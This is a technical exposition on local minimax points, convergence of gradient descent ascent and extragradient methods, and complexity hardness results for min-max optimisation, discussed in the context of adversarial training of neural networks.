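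So (0, π) and (0, −π) are not local minimax points. The only ones are (1, −2.94) and its mirror image (−1, 2.94), at the edges of the range of x. At (1, −2.94) the slope in x is −0.59, so the only feasible move in x, to the left, raises f, and y is at the top of the low hump. The pair is therefore a local Nash equilibrium and hence a local minimax point. Both points are bad solutions, because φ is highest, at 1.65, when x = 1 or x = −1. Both also solve the reversed problem, in which y commits first. The definition of a local minimax point was meant to respect the order of moves, but here it accepts only solutions of the reversed problem.

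A local minimax point may not exist, even on a compact set. An example is f(x, y) = y² − 2xy with x and y in [−1, 1], where any local maximum in y must be at y = 1 or y = −1. If it is at y = 1, then x < 1 and f = 1 − 2x. Increasing x slightly lowers this value, and no small change in y can restore it, so the point is not local minimax. The same argument rules out y = −1, with x decreasing instead.

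Networks with ReLUs need one more adjustment because they give f kinks. Jiang and Chen prove first-order conditions for local minimax points of such functions, and the conditions treat x and y differently. The function f = −|x − y| shows why. The origin is a local minimax point because y can match x and keep the loss at 0. But with y fixed at 0, the loss is −|x|, which falls at rate 1 in both directions, so the ordinary first-order test in x rejects a correct solution. Jiang and Chen instead use Clarke's generalised directional derivative in x, which takes the highest slope found arbitrarily close to the point. Here it is 1 in both directions, so the origin passes.

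### The second-order test

For a smooth f, second derivatives can often settle whether a stationary pair in the interior is a local minimax point. Write A, B and C for the matrices of second derivatives ∇²_xx f, ∇²_yy f and ∇²_xy f at the pair. If x moves by u and y by v, the loss changes by about

½uᵀAu + uᵀCv + ½vᵀBv.

Suppose B is negative definite, so that f curves downwards in every y direction. The best response is then v = −B⁻¹Cᵀu, and substituting it leaves ½uᵀSu, where

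S = A − CB⁻¹Cᵀ

is the Schur complement. It is the curvature in x of the loss that remains after the attacker has responded. If B is negative definite and S is positive definite, the pair is a local minimax point, and Jin and colleagues call it strict. In the other direction, every local minimax point has B negative semidefinite, and if B is in fact negative definite, S is positive semidefinite.

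For −x² + 5xy − y² at the origin, A = B = −2 and C = 5, so S = −2 + 25/2 = 10.5, which matches the second derivative of 21x²/4. The origin is not a local Nash equilibrium, because that would require A ≥ 0. For sin(x + y) at a pair where the sine is 1, A, B and C are all −1, so S = 0. Such a pair satisfies the necessary condition but not the sufficient one.

### Gradient descent ascent with a fast inner player

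Local minimax points are of limited use unless a practical method can find them. Gradient descent ascent updates both variables at once, y with step size η and x with step size η/τ. When η is small, this is similar to taking τ ascent steps for every descent step. Jin and colleagues ask which pairs (x, y) attract the method, meaning that a linear approximation of its updates near the pair shrinks displacements from it in every direction.

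In the example −x² + 5xy − y² with very small steps, the motion near the origin is

dx/dt = (2x − 5y)/τ and dy/dt = 5x − 2y.

The matrix of this system has determinant 21/τ, which is positive, and trace 2/τ − 2, so the origin attracts exactly when τ > 1. With τ = 100 the eigenvalues are −0.112 and −1.868, close to −S/τ = −0.105 and B = −2. In general, as τ grows, one group of eigenvalues approaches those of B and the other approaches those of −S/τ. For large τ, all of them have negative real parts when B is negative definite and S is positive definite, which are the conditions for a strict local minimax point.

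Every strict local minimax point therefore attracts the method once τ is large enough. Conversely, a pair that continues to attract the method as τ → ∞ is either a strict local minimax point or one where B is singular. A theorem by Fiez and Ratliff, restated in *Two-timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points* (Chae, Kim and Kim, 2023), sharpens this for a single stationary pair with invertible B. Such a pair is a strict local minimax point if and only if it attracts the method for every τ above some finite threshold.

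No single value of τ works for every function. The origin is a strict local minimax point of −x² + 0.2xy − 0.005y², but it repels the method unless τ exceeds 200. If τ is too small, the method can also converge to a point that is not a solution. For f = x² + 2xy + y²/2, it converges to the origin when the step sizes are equal (τ = 1), even though y should maximise f and the origin is a local minimum in y. The origin repels the method when τ exceeds 2.

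These results apply only to runs that start near the pair, and elsewhere gradient descent ascent may cycle. They also assume that y carries over between steps, whereas PGD training usually restarts its search on every batch. So the theorem does not quite cover adversarial training as developers usually run it.

### Degenerate exceptions

When B is singular, f is flat to second order in some y direction and the theorem is inconclusive. The simplest case is f = xy at the origin, which is a local Nash equilibrium. If y is restricted to [−1, 1], x = 0 also minimises φ = |x|. One step of gradient descent ascent moves (x, y) to (x − ηy/τ, y + ηx), which multiplies τx² + y² by 1 + η²/τ. The method therefore spirals away from the solution for every τ, though more slowly when τ is larger. Chae and colleagues prove that for a class of such degenerate points and large enough τ, the starting points that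 lead to them have measure zero.

Their remedy is the extragradient method, which takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and then applies that gradient from the original position. For f = xy, with s = η/√τ, each step multiplies the same quantity by 1 − s² + s⁴, which is below 1 when s is below 1, so the method converges.

More generally, Chae and colleagues replace S by a restricted Schur complement, which measures the curvature only along x directions that do not change the slope in the flat y directions. The other x directions need no test because the attacker can respond along a flat y direction. In f = −x² + 2xy, for instance, the attacker can restore the loss to 0 after any change in x by choosing y = x/2. Chae and colleagues show that, under conditions on the step size and on degeneracy, the points that attract extragradient for all large τ have a negative semidefinite B and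 a positive semidefinite restricted Schur complement.

Those conditions are necessary for the local minimax points they consider, but not sufficient. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity*, give the example

f(x,y) = x²/2 + xy + p(y), with p(y) = 0.02(1 − cos 10y)².

Near y = 0, p is about 50y⁴, so its second derivative at 0 is zero and the origin passes the test. But p is positive on both sides, so y = 0 is a local minimum of f(0,·), and extragradient can converge to a point that is locally the worst choice for the attacker. In 2023, Chae, Kim and Kim posed the open problem of whether any first-order method (one that uses only values and gradients of f) converges only to local minimax points.

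### Calm local minimax points

The answer so far covers a slightly smaller class, the calm local minimax points. The original definition sets no limit on how slowly the response radius h(δ) shrinks. *Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2023) calls a local minimax point calm if h(δ) ≤ κδ for some constant κ and all small δ. The attacker's response is then at most κ times as large as the defender's move.

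Their example of a point that is not calm is the origin for f = −x² + 2xy³ − y⁶, which equals −(x − y³)². The attacker's best answer is y = x^(1/3), which brings the loss to 0, so the origin is both a local and a global minimax point. But when x moves from 0 to 0.001, y has to move by 0.1, a hundred times as far, and when x moves by only a millionth, y has to move ten thousand times as far. This ratio grows without limit as x approaches 0, so no κ is large enough to bound it.

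The restriction often excludes no points. Ma and colleagues show that a local minimax point in the interior is calm if B is negative definite there. A global minimax point is calm, and therefore also a local minimax point, if for every x near x* some global maximiser lies within κ‖x − x*‖ of y*. The pair (0, −π) fails this condition, since for any x above 0 the only global maximiser is near π.

### Adding comparisons to gradients

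Hu and Simchi-Levi give a partial answer to the open problem. Gradients alone cannot distinguish a very flat minimum in y from a maximum, so their algorithm also compares values of f. Each round has two parts:

1. Take a gradient step, down in x and up in y, with y moving faster. An extra term pulls y towards an auxiliary variable that trails slowly behind it. This damps the spiralling that occurs for f = xy.
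2. Draw a random point y′ within a distance r of the new y, and compare the two losses at the new x. Move to y′ only if its loss is higher by more than a margin, which shrinks to zero as the gradient does and y settles.

The margin prevents the comparisons from disturbing a correct solution. Near the origin of f = xy, about half of random moves raise the loss slightly. In 30 runs of 2,000 rounds, the version without the margin accepted a median of about 1,005 such moves and did not converge to the solution, while the version with the margin accepted none and converged.

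The full algorithm also checks whether its steps shrink geometrically. If they do not, it restarts with a different r, pull and speed ratio. At first it restarts near the current point, but after a set number of failures it draws starting points from a normal distribution.

Hu and Simchi-Levi prove a local and a global theorem. Both assume that x and y are unrestricted and that f is twice continuously differentiable, with second derivatives bounded everywhere by a known constant. The local theorem covers any calm local minimax point that is nondegenerate, meaning that the full matrix of second derivatives in x and y together is invertible. (B alone may be singular, as it is for xy.) If the algorithm starts close enough to such a point, it reaches the point or converges to it, at a geometric rate after finitely many restarts. The global theorem also assumes that *every* stationary point is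 nondegenerate and that at least one calm local minimax point exists. Under these assumptions, the algorithm converges with probability one to a calm local minimax point from any nonstationary start.

This leaves the problem open for degenerate points and points that are not calm. Hu and Simchi-Levi also list running-time bounds and noisy gradients as future work. The global theorem relies on random restarts eventually landing near a solution, but it doesn't bound how many restarts that takes.

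Nondegeneracy is a serious restriction for neural networks. A standard classifier computes its probabilities from the differences between its output scores, so adding the same number to all the output biases doesn't change its predictions. The loss is constant along that direction in weight space, so the full matrix of second derivatives is singular at every point. Fixing one output bias at zero removes this redundancy, but ReLU networks have others, since scaling up one layer and scaling down the next can leave the function unchanged.

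Hu and Simchi-Levi ran their experiments with fixed settings and no restarts. On the function with p(y), they started 30 runs near the origin and gave each method 300,000 iterations. The runs with comparisons approached the local minimax points (0.28, −0.28) and (−0.28, 0.28). The same algorithm without comparisons approached the origin, as did two extragradient methods.

### What a local solution implies about φ

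Suppose an algorithm has found a local minimax point. For every x close enough to x*, φ(x) is at least the maximum of f(x,·) near y*, which is at least f(x*,y*). Subtracting and adding φ(x*) gives

φ(x) ≥ φ(x*) − [φ(x*) − f(x*,y*)].

The bracket is the value gap at y*, so no nearby x improves the worst-case loss by more than this gap. If y* is a global maximiser, the gap is zero and x* is a local minimum of φ. Otherwise (x*, φ(x*)) may be anywhere on the graph of φ, because the definition restricts f only near y*.

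The three local Nash equilibria in the table are also local minimax points. For the function with p(y), y must now lie between −1 and 1.

| Loss | Pair | f at the pair | φ at that x | Lowest φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2xy − cos y | (1, −2.94) | 0.39 | 1.65 | 1 |
| Two-peak example | (1, −1) | 0 | 5 | 1.56 |
| x²/2 + xy + p(y) | (0.28, −0.28) | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.08 |

In the last row, the worst-case loss is lowest at x = 0, which is also the x of the origin, the stationary point that the algorithms in the comparisons were meant to escape. The origin has the wrong y, and Hu and Simchi-Levi are right that it is not a local minimax point, but a developer who deployed x = 0 would face a worst-case loss of 0.08, compared with 0.38 for the x that the better algorithm finds. (If y is unrestricted, as in the experiments, φ is infinite at every x except 0.) Mangoubi and Vishnoi address this kind of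 difficulty with their greedy adversarial equilibrium, which limits the adversary.

Jin and colleagues show that every global minimax point is also a local minimax point if, for every x, all local maxima of f(x,·) are global maxima and f(x,·) is strongly concave near each of them. Strong concavity makes the local maximum at y* move by at most a constant times the change in x, so the attacker can follow it with a small response. It is still a global maximum, so the value of f there is φ(x), which is at least φ(x*).

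The function sin(x + y) satisfies the condition, since all its peaks have height 1. For 0.2xy − cos y, the two peaks have equal height only at x = 0, so the condition fails. Under the condition, the y* of a local minimax point is a global maximiser at x*, so x* is a local minimum of φ, though perhaps not a global one. But if all local maxima are global, any ascent that reaches a local maximum is an exact max-oracle, and the convergence theorem for max-oracles applies without any of these local notions.

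## How hard is it to find even a stationary point?

A first-order stationary pair exists under mild conditions, and it is easy to check whether a given pair is stationary, but no method can find one quickly for every nonconvex-nonconcave f. In this section, a pair is ε-stationary if, to first order, no feasible change of x alone lowers f by more than ε and no feasible change of y alone raises f by more than ε.

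### Why minimisation is easier

The bound of about 1/ε² gradients for a single smooth function follows from how much each step lowers the function. If f is ℓ-smooth and has gradient g at the current point, a step of −g/ℓ lowers f by at least ‖g‖²/(2ℓ). So while the gradient's norm is above ε, every step lowers f by at least ε²/(2ℓ). If ℓ = 1, ε = 0.01 and f takes values between 0 and 1, each step lowers f by at least 0.00005, so there can be at most 20,000 such steps, in any number of dimensions.

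Each half of the stationarity condition for a pair is just as easy to satisfy on its own. Ascent on y with x fixed satisfies the condition for y, and descent on x with y fixed satisfies the condition for x. Satisfying both at once is harder because every step in x changes the gradient in y. The value of f also rises and falls along the way, as in the cycles described earlier, so it no longer gives a bound on the number of steps.

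This explains why the usual proof fails. Showing that every other method fails too takes much more work.

### Queries, PPAD and CLS

One way to measure difficulty is to count queries. The algorithm is told only that f is smooth, and each query returns the value and gradient of f at one point. A query lower bound shows that, for some f, the algorithm must make many queries to find a solution. The function with a single bump at a random corner gave such a bound for the inner maximisation. Query lower bounds need no unproved assumptions, and they hold however much computation the algorithm does between queries.

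A developer can read the network's code as well as query it, so the other measure of difficulty is running time when the algorithm is given a program that computes f and its gradient. The known hardness results for this measure are conditional. They show that a fast algorithm would also give fast algorithms for a whole class of problems that have no known fast algorithm.

A stationary pair always exists, so finding one doesn't suit the class NP, whose hard problems are about whether a solution exists. In *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, Daskalakis and colleagues prove NP-hardness for a stronger target: deciding whether f has a Nash equilibrium when the players may make moves of any size, even if a constant error is acceptable. The function (x − y)², with both variables between 0 and 1, has no such equilibrium, because y does best at the end farther from x, and x does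 best by matching y.

The relevant class for problems that always have a solution is PPAD, which is based on a task called End-of-a-Line. The task uses a graph with 2ⁿ vertices, each with at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out, so the graph can contain only lines, loops and isolated vertices. Two short programs compute the next and the previous vertex. Given these programs and one vertex where a line starts, the task is to find any other end of a line. One must exist because the line that starts at the known vertex has to end somewhere. Following that line always finds one, but for n = 100 it may take 10³⁰ steps.

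PPAD contains every problem that reduces to this one. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is PPAD-complete, and so is finding an approximate fixed point of a continuous map from a cube to itself.

If every vertex also has a number, and the numbers increase along each arrow, the problem becomes End-of-Potential-Line. This version is complete for the smaller class CLS, which consists of the problems in both PPAD and the local search class PLS. Finding a stationary point of a single smooth function is also CLS-complete, and there the function's value serves as the number.

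That is consistent with the count of 1/ε², because the two statements concern different accuracies. At ε = 0.01, 1/ε² is 10,000. At ε = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which takes only 100 binary digits to write down, it is about 10⁶⁰. Minimisation is hard only when the required accuracy runs to many digits, whereas min-max problems with many variables become hard at much coarser accuracies.

### Constraints that tie x and y together

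Daskalakis and colleagues presented the first hardness result for stationary pairs in 2021. They allow joint linear constraints, so the allowed values of y can depend on x and vice versa. In that setting, finding an approximately stationary pair is PPAD-complete even when 1/ε and the smoothness constant grow only polynomially with the dimension d. They also prove that any algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in at least one of d, 1/ε and the constants bounding the slopes and smoothness of f.

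A function of one variable each shows what the joint constraint contributes. Suppose we want a fixed point of G(x) = x² on the interval from 0 to 1, and let

f(x,y) = (x − G(x))(x − y).

The derivative in y is −(x − G(x)). The derivative in x is x − G(x) plus a term proportional to x − y. If a constraint keeps x and y close, that term is small, so descent in x and ascent in y both move towards G(x). One variable may reach the edge of the constraint, but the other can still move the same way. The pair can therefore be stationary only where x ≈ G(x). With G(x) = x² and the constraint |x − y| ≤ 0.1, every stationary pair has x² within 0.1 of x.

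Without the constraint, the pair (2/3, 0) is also stationary, but 2/3 is not a fixed point because its square is 4/9. A solution of the min-max problem therefore no longer always gives a fixed point, so the encoding fails.

In adversarial training, the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 levels whatever the network's weights are. The constraints on x and y are therefore separate, so the 2021 result does not apply. The f in that result's construction is linear in y, and hence concave. Such problems are tractable with separate constraints, so the hardness came from the joint constraint. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) shows that the problem is PPAD-hard even for a bilinear f if the two players face different constraints on the pair.

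### Hardness with separate constraints

Putting the closeness of x and y into the objective does not solve the problem, because the players have opposite goals. A term that rewards x for approaching y also rewards y for moving away from x.

In February 2026, Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) got around this in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, which shows that finding a stationary pair is PPAD-hard when x and y each range freely over their own cube. Their f combines two PPAD-hard problems. One is a circuit puzzle that represents each bit by the distance between a block of x-variables and a block of y-variables. The other is a linear problem embedded in every block, which works only when x and y are close. At a stationary pair, either all the gates are correct, which gives a solution to the circuit puzzle, or some gate has failed because x and y are close where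 they should be apart, which gives a solution to the linear problem.

The hardness holds when 1/ε is polynomial in d, so no algorithm can solve the problem in time polynomial in d and 1/ε unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm. The earlier work had already shown that the problem is in PPAD, so it is PPAD-complete.

### Exponentially many queries

The February proof gives no query bound because an algorithm can read a full description of both its ingredients. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi et al., May 2026) replaces them with problems that hide information. Its proof goes roughly as follows.

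1. **Start with a hidden fixed point.** A result from 1989 shows that finding an approximate fixed point of a map on a D-dimensional cube can take a number of queries exponential in D, even at a fixed accuracy. It is enough to know, at each point of a coarse grid, whether the map raises or lowers each coordinate. Store these answers in a table that the algorithm can only query.
2. **Encode the search in a circuit.** The circuit has loops, and each node is 0, 1 or undecided. Besides ordinary logic gates it has gates that look up entries in the hidden table. Any assignment that satisfies every gate reveals an approximate fixed point. The number of nodes, m, grows at most like D³.
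3. **Turn the circuit into a smooth f.** Each node gets a block of x-variables and a block of y-variables. The node counts as 0 if the squared distance between the blocks is at most 3m, and as 1 if it is at least 3m + 1. A smooth function of the input blocks computes what each gate should output.
4. **Make errors costly.** If a gate should output 0, then in nearly every coordinate one variable chases the other to a wall of the cube and catches it there, so the blocks end up close. If the gate should output 1, an extra term switches on. At a stationary pair the blocks are then far apart, as they should be, or the midpoint of some part of them is an approximate fixed point of a second map. That map encodes the same circuit, so its fixed points also solve the puzzle.
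5. **Count the queries.** Computing f or its gradient at one point takes only polynomially many look-ups in the table. A method that found stationary pairs with polynomially many queries would therefore find the hidden fixed point with polynomially many, which is impossible.

The fourth step is complicated because each block also feeds into later gates, which disturbs its gradient by an amount not known in advance. The construction therefore gives each node many copies of its variables, each with a different correction term. The corrections are evenly spaced over a range wide enough that some of them nearly cancel the disturbance.

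After rescaling so that f and its gradient are both 1-Lipschitz, the theorem shows that when ε is as small as some fixed power of 1/d, any algorithm needs at least 2^(d^c) queries in the worst case, for some constant c > 0. The bound also covers algorithms that query higher derivatives, up to any fixed order.

The hardness result doesn't cover a fixed ε. For example, an algorithm that used d^(1/ε) queries would be polynomial in d for every fixed ε, and nobody has ruled out such an algorithm.

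### Quadratic polynomials

Finding an ε-stationary pair over the cube is PPAD-hard even for quadratic polynomials, again with 1/ε polynomial in d. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues proved this in June 2026 in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*. They also showed that the problem stays hard when the polynomial has no squared terms and each variable appears in at most three terms. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, independently proved PPAD-completeness for quadratics at the same accuracy.

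The June proof first builds a hard cubic polynomial and then replaces each cube θ³ by a quadratic with helper variables z₁, …, z_k, which belong to the maximising player:

Σᵢ (6i/k²)(θ − i/k)zᵢ.

Maximising over the helpers sets zᵢ to 1 when θ is above i/k and to 0 when it is below. The slope in θ is then the sum of the coefficients of the helpers set to 1, which is close to 3θ², the slope of θ³. With k = 10 and θ = 0.55, the first five helpers are 1 and the slope is 0.90, compared with 0.9075 for θ³. The maximum can replace θ³ because stationarity depends only on slopes.

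Quadratics also show how much the number of queries and the computation time can differ. The gradient of a quadratic in 2d variables is a linear function plus a constant, so 2d + 1 well-chosen gradient queries determine it. This rules out an exponential lower bound on queries for quadratics, but there may still be no fast way to compute a stationary pair, even when f is fully known.

### One variable for each player

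One way to see how much of this depends on having many variables is to study the smallest case, where x and y are single numbers between 0 and 1. Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026) do this in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*. They measure accuracy by how far one projected step of gradient descent ascent moves the pair.

With one variable and no opponent, bisection on the sign of the slope finds a stationary point to accuracy ε in about log(1/ε) steps. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that adding one opposing variable makes the problem CLS-hard, so no algorithm solves it in time polynomial in log(1/ε) unless all of CLS is solvable in polynomial time. They also prove that deterministic algorithms need at least on the order of 1/√ε queries. Making ε a hundred times smaller adds about seven steps to bisection but multiplies this lower bound by ten.

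With two variables, the problem is still easy at moderate accuracy. A grid with spacing proportional to ε has about 1/ε² points, and smoothness guarantees that one of them is good enough. With d variables for each player, the same grid has about 1/ε^(2d) points, which is why the stronger results need the dimension to grow.

| Result | Setting | Accuracy | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daskalakis and colleagues, 2021 | Joint constraints | 1/ε polynomial in d | Polynomial time unless PPAD = P; polynomially many queries |
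| Bernasconi and Castiglioni, February 2026 | Separate constraints | 1/ε polynomial in d | Polynomial time unless PPAD = P |
| Bernasconi and colleagues, May 2026 | Separate constraints | 1/ε polynomial in d | Polynomially many queries |
| Bernasconi and colleagues, June 2026 | Separate constraints, quadratic f | 1/ε polynomial in d | Polynomial time unless PPAD = P |
| Kalavasis and colleagues, October 2026 | One variable each | ε with many digits | Time polynomial in log(1/ε) unless CLS is in P; fewer than about 1/√ε queries (deterministic) |

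### A method that converges, slowly

A method can still reach a stationary pair eventually, and STay-ON-the-Ridge, by Daskalakis and colleagues, does so in finite time. It starts at the corner of the cube where every coordinate is 0 and deals with the coordinates one at a time. A coordinate is satisfied if the player who controls it cannot gain, to first order, by changing it. While the method works on a new coordinate, it follows a curve along which the earlier ones stay satisfied, using second derivatives to find the curve's direction. If the curve reaches a face of the cube, the method may have to return to an earlier coordinate.

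For f = (x − ½)(y − ½), the path goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0), up to (1, ½), and left to the solution at (½, ½). Gradient descent ascent spirals away from this solution.

No quantity improves steadily along such a path, so the convergence proof uses the End-of-a-Line argument. The method can change direction at only finitely many points. Each of these points has at most one successor and one predecessor, and the starting corner has no predecessor. The path therefore cannot enter a loop and can end only at a solution.

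The same argument allows the path to be extremely long. The paper's bound on the number of turning points grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. With the other constants set to 1, it is about 4 × 10⁸ for 10 coordinates and 8 × 10²¹ for 20. Actual paths may be much shorter, but the May lower bound applies to second-order methods, so no such method can be fast on every smooth f.

The theorem also needs three technical assumptions that exclude degenerate cases. Daskalakis and colleagues argue that a tiny random change to the problem should make these assumptions hold, but they have not proved this in general.

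### Concavity in y restores tractability

If f is concave in y and the constraints on x and y are separate, polynomially many gradients are enough to find an approximate stationary point. *Optimal Deterministic First-Order Oracle Complexity for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Pan, Zheng and Li, 2026) gives matching upper and lower bounds for deterministic methods that use values and gradients. Reducing the gradient norm of the Moreau envelope of φ to ε takes on the order of 1/ε³ queries. Finding a stationary pair, measured by the size of the remaining gradient in each variable, takes on the order of 1/ε^2.5. Up to constants, these are 10⁶ and 10⁵ queries at ε = 0.01, compared with 10¹² for the older 1/ε⁶ bounds.

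*A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity* (Zhang, Xu and So, 2026) reaches the same rates without an inner loop, using at most three gradient evaluations per round. So the hardness appears when f is nonconcave in y as well as nonconvex in x, and does not come from nonconvexity in x alone.

### How this fits with the max-oracle theorem

The convergence theorem for max-oracles allows f to be nonconcave in y and gives a polynomial bound on the number of steps. Suppose all the constants in the bound are 1 and we want a typical envelope gradient of 0.1. Then 640,000 oracle calls are enough if each returned value is within 0.00125 of the global maximum. The bound doesn't depend on the dimension, which seems to conflict with the fact that finding a stationary pair can take exponentially many queries.

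The theorem counts each oracle call as one step, however much computation it takes. Finding the global maximum can take exponentially many queries, and for some explicit functions it is NP-hard. The outer loop needs only polynomially many calls to reach a near-stationary point of φ, so the difficulty lies in carrying out those calls.

The two results also have different targets, and a method can reach one and miss the other. For 0.2xy − cos y, pairing the best x with an exact oracle's answer doesn't give a stationary pair. The function y² − 2xy has stationary pairs at values of x where φ is highest.

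So neither result follows from the other. The max-oracle theorem doesn't give a fast way to find stationary pairs, even with a perfect oracle. The hardness of finding stationary pairs doesn't prove that near-stationary points of φ are hard to reach. The evidence that they are hard to reach is the separate hardness of the inner maximisation.

### What the hardness does not show about trained networks

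Bernasconi and Castiglioni's theorem shows that, under the usual assumption about PPAD, no fast algorithm handles every smooth f. They present it as a more fundamental reason for the well-known trouble with training adversarial systems, but the theorem doesn't establish this, because nobody has shown that the losses of trained networks are among the hard cases.

With the constants in the May proof, each player has about 1.6 × 10⁶⁴ m¹² variables, where m is the number of circuit nodes, and ε has to be below 10⁻⁸². Since m can grow like D³, the dimension d of the min-max problem can grow like D³⁶, and the exponent in the query bound is proportional to the 36th root of d. For a trillion variables, that root is about 2.2. A more careful proof could probably give a much stronger bound, but the current one is uninformative for any network that anyone could build.

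The quadratic result weakens the objection that only exotic functions are hard, since a quadratic with three terms per variable is about as simple as a nonconvex-nonconcave function gets. However, its coefficients must encode a circuit, and there is no evidence that training on images produces a similar structure.

Even if stationary pairs were easy to find, that would not make adversarial training safe. In the two-peak example, training reached a stationary pair without difficulty and still ended with a poor worst-case loss. A developer needs a small value gap at the perturbations the attack returns. Whether a particular network allows that depends on its loss surface, and these theorems do not determine the answer.

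## Which extra assumptions make the inner problem solvable?

A gradient at ŷ describes f only near ŷ, so it can bound the value gap only if we know something about the shape of f(x,·) elsewhere in Y. Strong concavity would be enough, but neural network losses generally lack it. Researchers have therefore looked for weaker assumptions under which a local search that takes little compute still works.

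### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

The best known is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. For some μ > 0 and every y,

½‖∇_y f(x,y)‖² ≥ μ(φ(x) − f(x,y)).

Dividing this by μ shows that if the gradient at ŷ has norm g, the value gap is at most g²/(2μ). A point with zero gradient is therefore a global maximum, although f may curve upwards elsewhere and have many tied maximisers.

Take f(x,y) = ½x² − u² − 3 sin²u, where u = y − x and y is unrestricted. The maximum over y is at u = 0, so φ(x) = ½x². The function satisfies the PL condition in y with μ = 0.175, even though it is not concave in y (its curvature at u = π/2 is +4). The PL bound on the gap φ(x) − f(x,y) is tightest near u = 2.2, where the slope has size 1.55, the bound is 6.82 and the actual gap is 6.80. If ascent in y stops at a slope of size 0.1, the gap is at most 0.029.

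The search is also fast. A gradient step with step size 1/ℓ raises an ℓ-smooth f by at least g²/(2ℓ), which under the PL condition is at least μ/ℓ times the gap. So every step multiplies the gap by at most 1 − μ/ℓ. Here ℓ = 8, and 313 steps are enough to shrink the gap by a factor of 1000.

Nouiehed, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Solving a Class of Non-Convex Min-Max Games Using Iterative First Order Methods*, build a training loop on this. It runs about log(1/ε) ascent steps before each step on x and finds an ε-stationary pair after about 1/ε² outer steps. If several y are maximisers at x, they all have the same gradient in x, namely ∇φ(x). To see this, let y* be any one of them and move x by a small v. The gradient in y at y* then has norm at most ℓ‖v‖, so the objective at y* is within ℓ²‖v‖²/(2μ) of the new maximum. This gap is second order in v, so the gradient in x at y* must equal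 ∇φ(x). The descent corollary that fails in general is therefore true here.

Nouiehed and colleagues point out that others have proved the PL condition for over-parameterised deep networks. But those proofs concern the training loss as a function of the *weights*, whereas the attacker maximises the loss as a function of the input.

A worse problem is that their definition lets y range over the whole space, where a smooth classification loss cannot satisfy the condition unless the attacker has no influence at all. If we take downhill steps in y from any input whose loss is below the maximum, each step lowers the loss by at least μ/ℓ times the gap to the maximum. The gap grows with every step, so the loss eventually falls below any number, which is impossible for cross-entropy because it is never negative.

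For other losses, one might assume the condition on the whole space and then restrict y to a box. That doesn't work either. The function

f(y) = −(y₁ − 3 cos(πy₂/2))² − ¼(y₂ − 1)²

satisfies the PL condition on the plane with μ ≈ 0.02, and its maximum is 0 at (0, 1). Now confine y₁ and y₂ to between −1 and 1. The uphill route follows the curve y₁ = 3 cos(πy₂/2), which leaves the box and comes back in further along. An ascent from the far side gets stuck against the wall near (1, −0.76), at a stationary point with a value gap of 0.79.

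### The Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz version

The Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz (KL) condition takes the walls into account and also allows flatter peaks. Let s(x,y) be the size of the gradient in y after removing whatever part only pushes against the boundary of Y. The condition is

s(x,y) ≥ C(φ(x) − f(x,y))^θ

for constants C > 0 and θ between 0 and 1, so the value gap is at most (s/C)^(1/θ). With θ = ½ and no walls this is the PL condition. The function −y⁴ is too flat at the top for PL, but it satisfies the KL inequality with θ = ¾ and C = 4. A larger θ makes a small slope less informative: for C = 1 and s = 0.01, the gap is at most 0.0001 if θ = ½ and 0.002 if θ = ¾.

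Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, in *Universal Gradient Descent Ascent Method for Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization*, assume this inequality for every y in Y. Their method updates x and y once per round while pulling both towards slowly moving averages. It reaches an ε-stationary pair in about 1/ε⁴ rounds without knowing θ. A user who knows θ can reduce this to about 1/ε² rounds when θ is at most ½, and about 1/ε⁴ᶿ when θ is larger. In experiments, the method converged on four standard examples that violate all the usual conditions and make other methods cycle or diverge. Zheng and colleagues leave open whether convergence can be proved without such a condition.

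Requiring the inequality to hold on all of Y is still a strong assumption. The inequality fails if the loss has a local minimum inside the box, because the gradient is zero there. Such minima are probably common near the centre of the box, which is the unmodified image, because ordinary training lowers the loss at that point.

### Requiring the inequality only near the top

Lu and Wang (2025), in *A first-order method for nonconvex–nonconcave minimax problems under a local Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz condition*, assume the KL inequality only for those y whose value gap is at most a·S(x)^σ, where a and σ are positive constants and S(x) is the norm of the smallest subgradient of the outer objective at x. Where the gap is larger, the loss may have local minima, saddle points and local maxima that are not global.

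Because S(x) depends on x, so does the region. Their example has the inner loss

−(1 − y²)² + x(1 − y²)³, with x between 1 and 2 and y between −1 and 1.

There is a true peak of height x − 1 at y = 0 and a false peak of height 0 at each end. After they add a term in x alone, the outer objective has slope x − 1 and its stationary point is x = 1. No version of the KL inequality holds on all of Y, because the slope is zero at the false peaks. But it holds with C = θ = ½ wherever the gap is at most (x − 1)/2:

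| x | Height of the true peak | Region where the inequality holds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | \|y\| up to 0.39 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | \|y\| up to 0.20 |
| 1.01 | 0.01 | \|y\| up to 0.07 |

So the closer x gets to the solution, the closer f at the current y must stay to the maximum φ. The algorithm keeps this gap small by taking short outer steps. Suppose the gap is at most aε^σ/2, and f changes by at most L per unit of distance in x. If x moves by at most aε^σ/(4L), then f at that y and φ each change by at most aε^σ/4, so the gap stays within aε^σ. As long as S(x) is above ε, y is still inside the region, and ascent can bring the gap back down.

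However, the method needs an initial y that is already nearly optimal, so the inner problem must first be solved near-globally at one x. Lu and Wang suggest making this easier by choosing an initial x at which f is concave in y.

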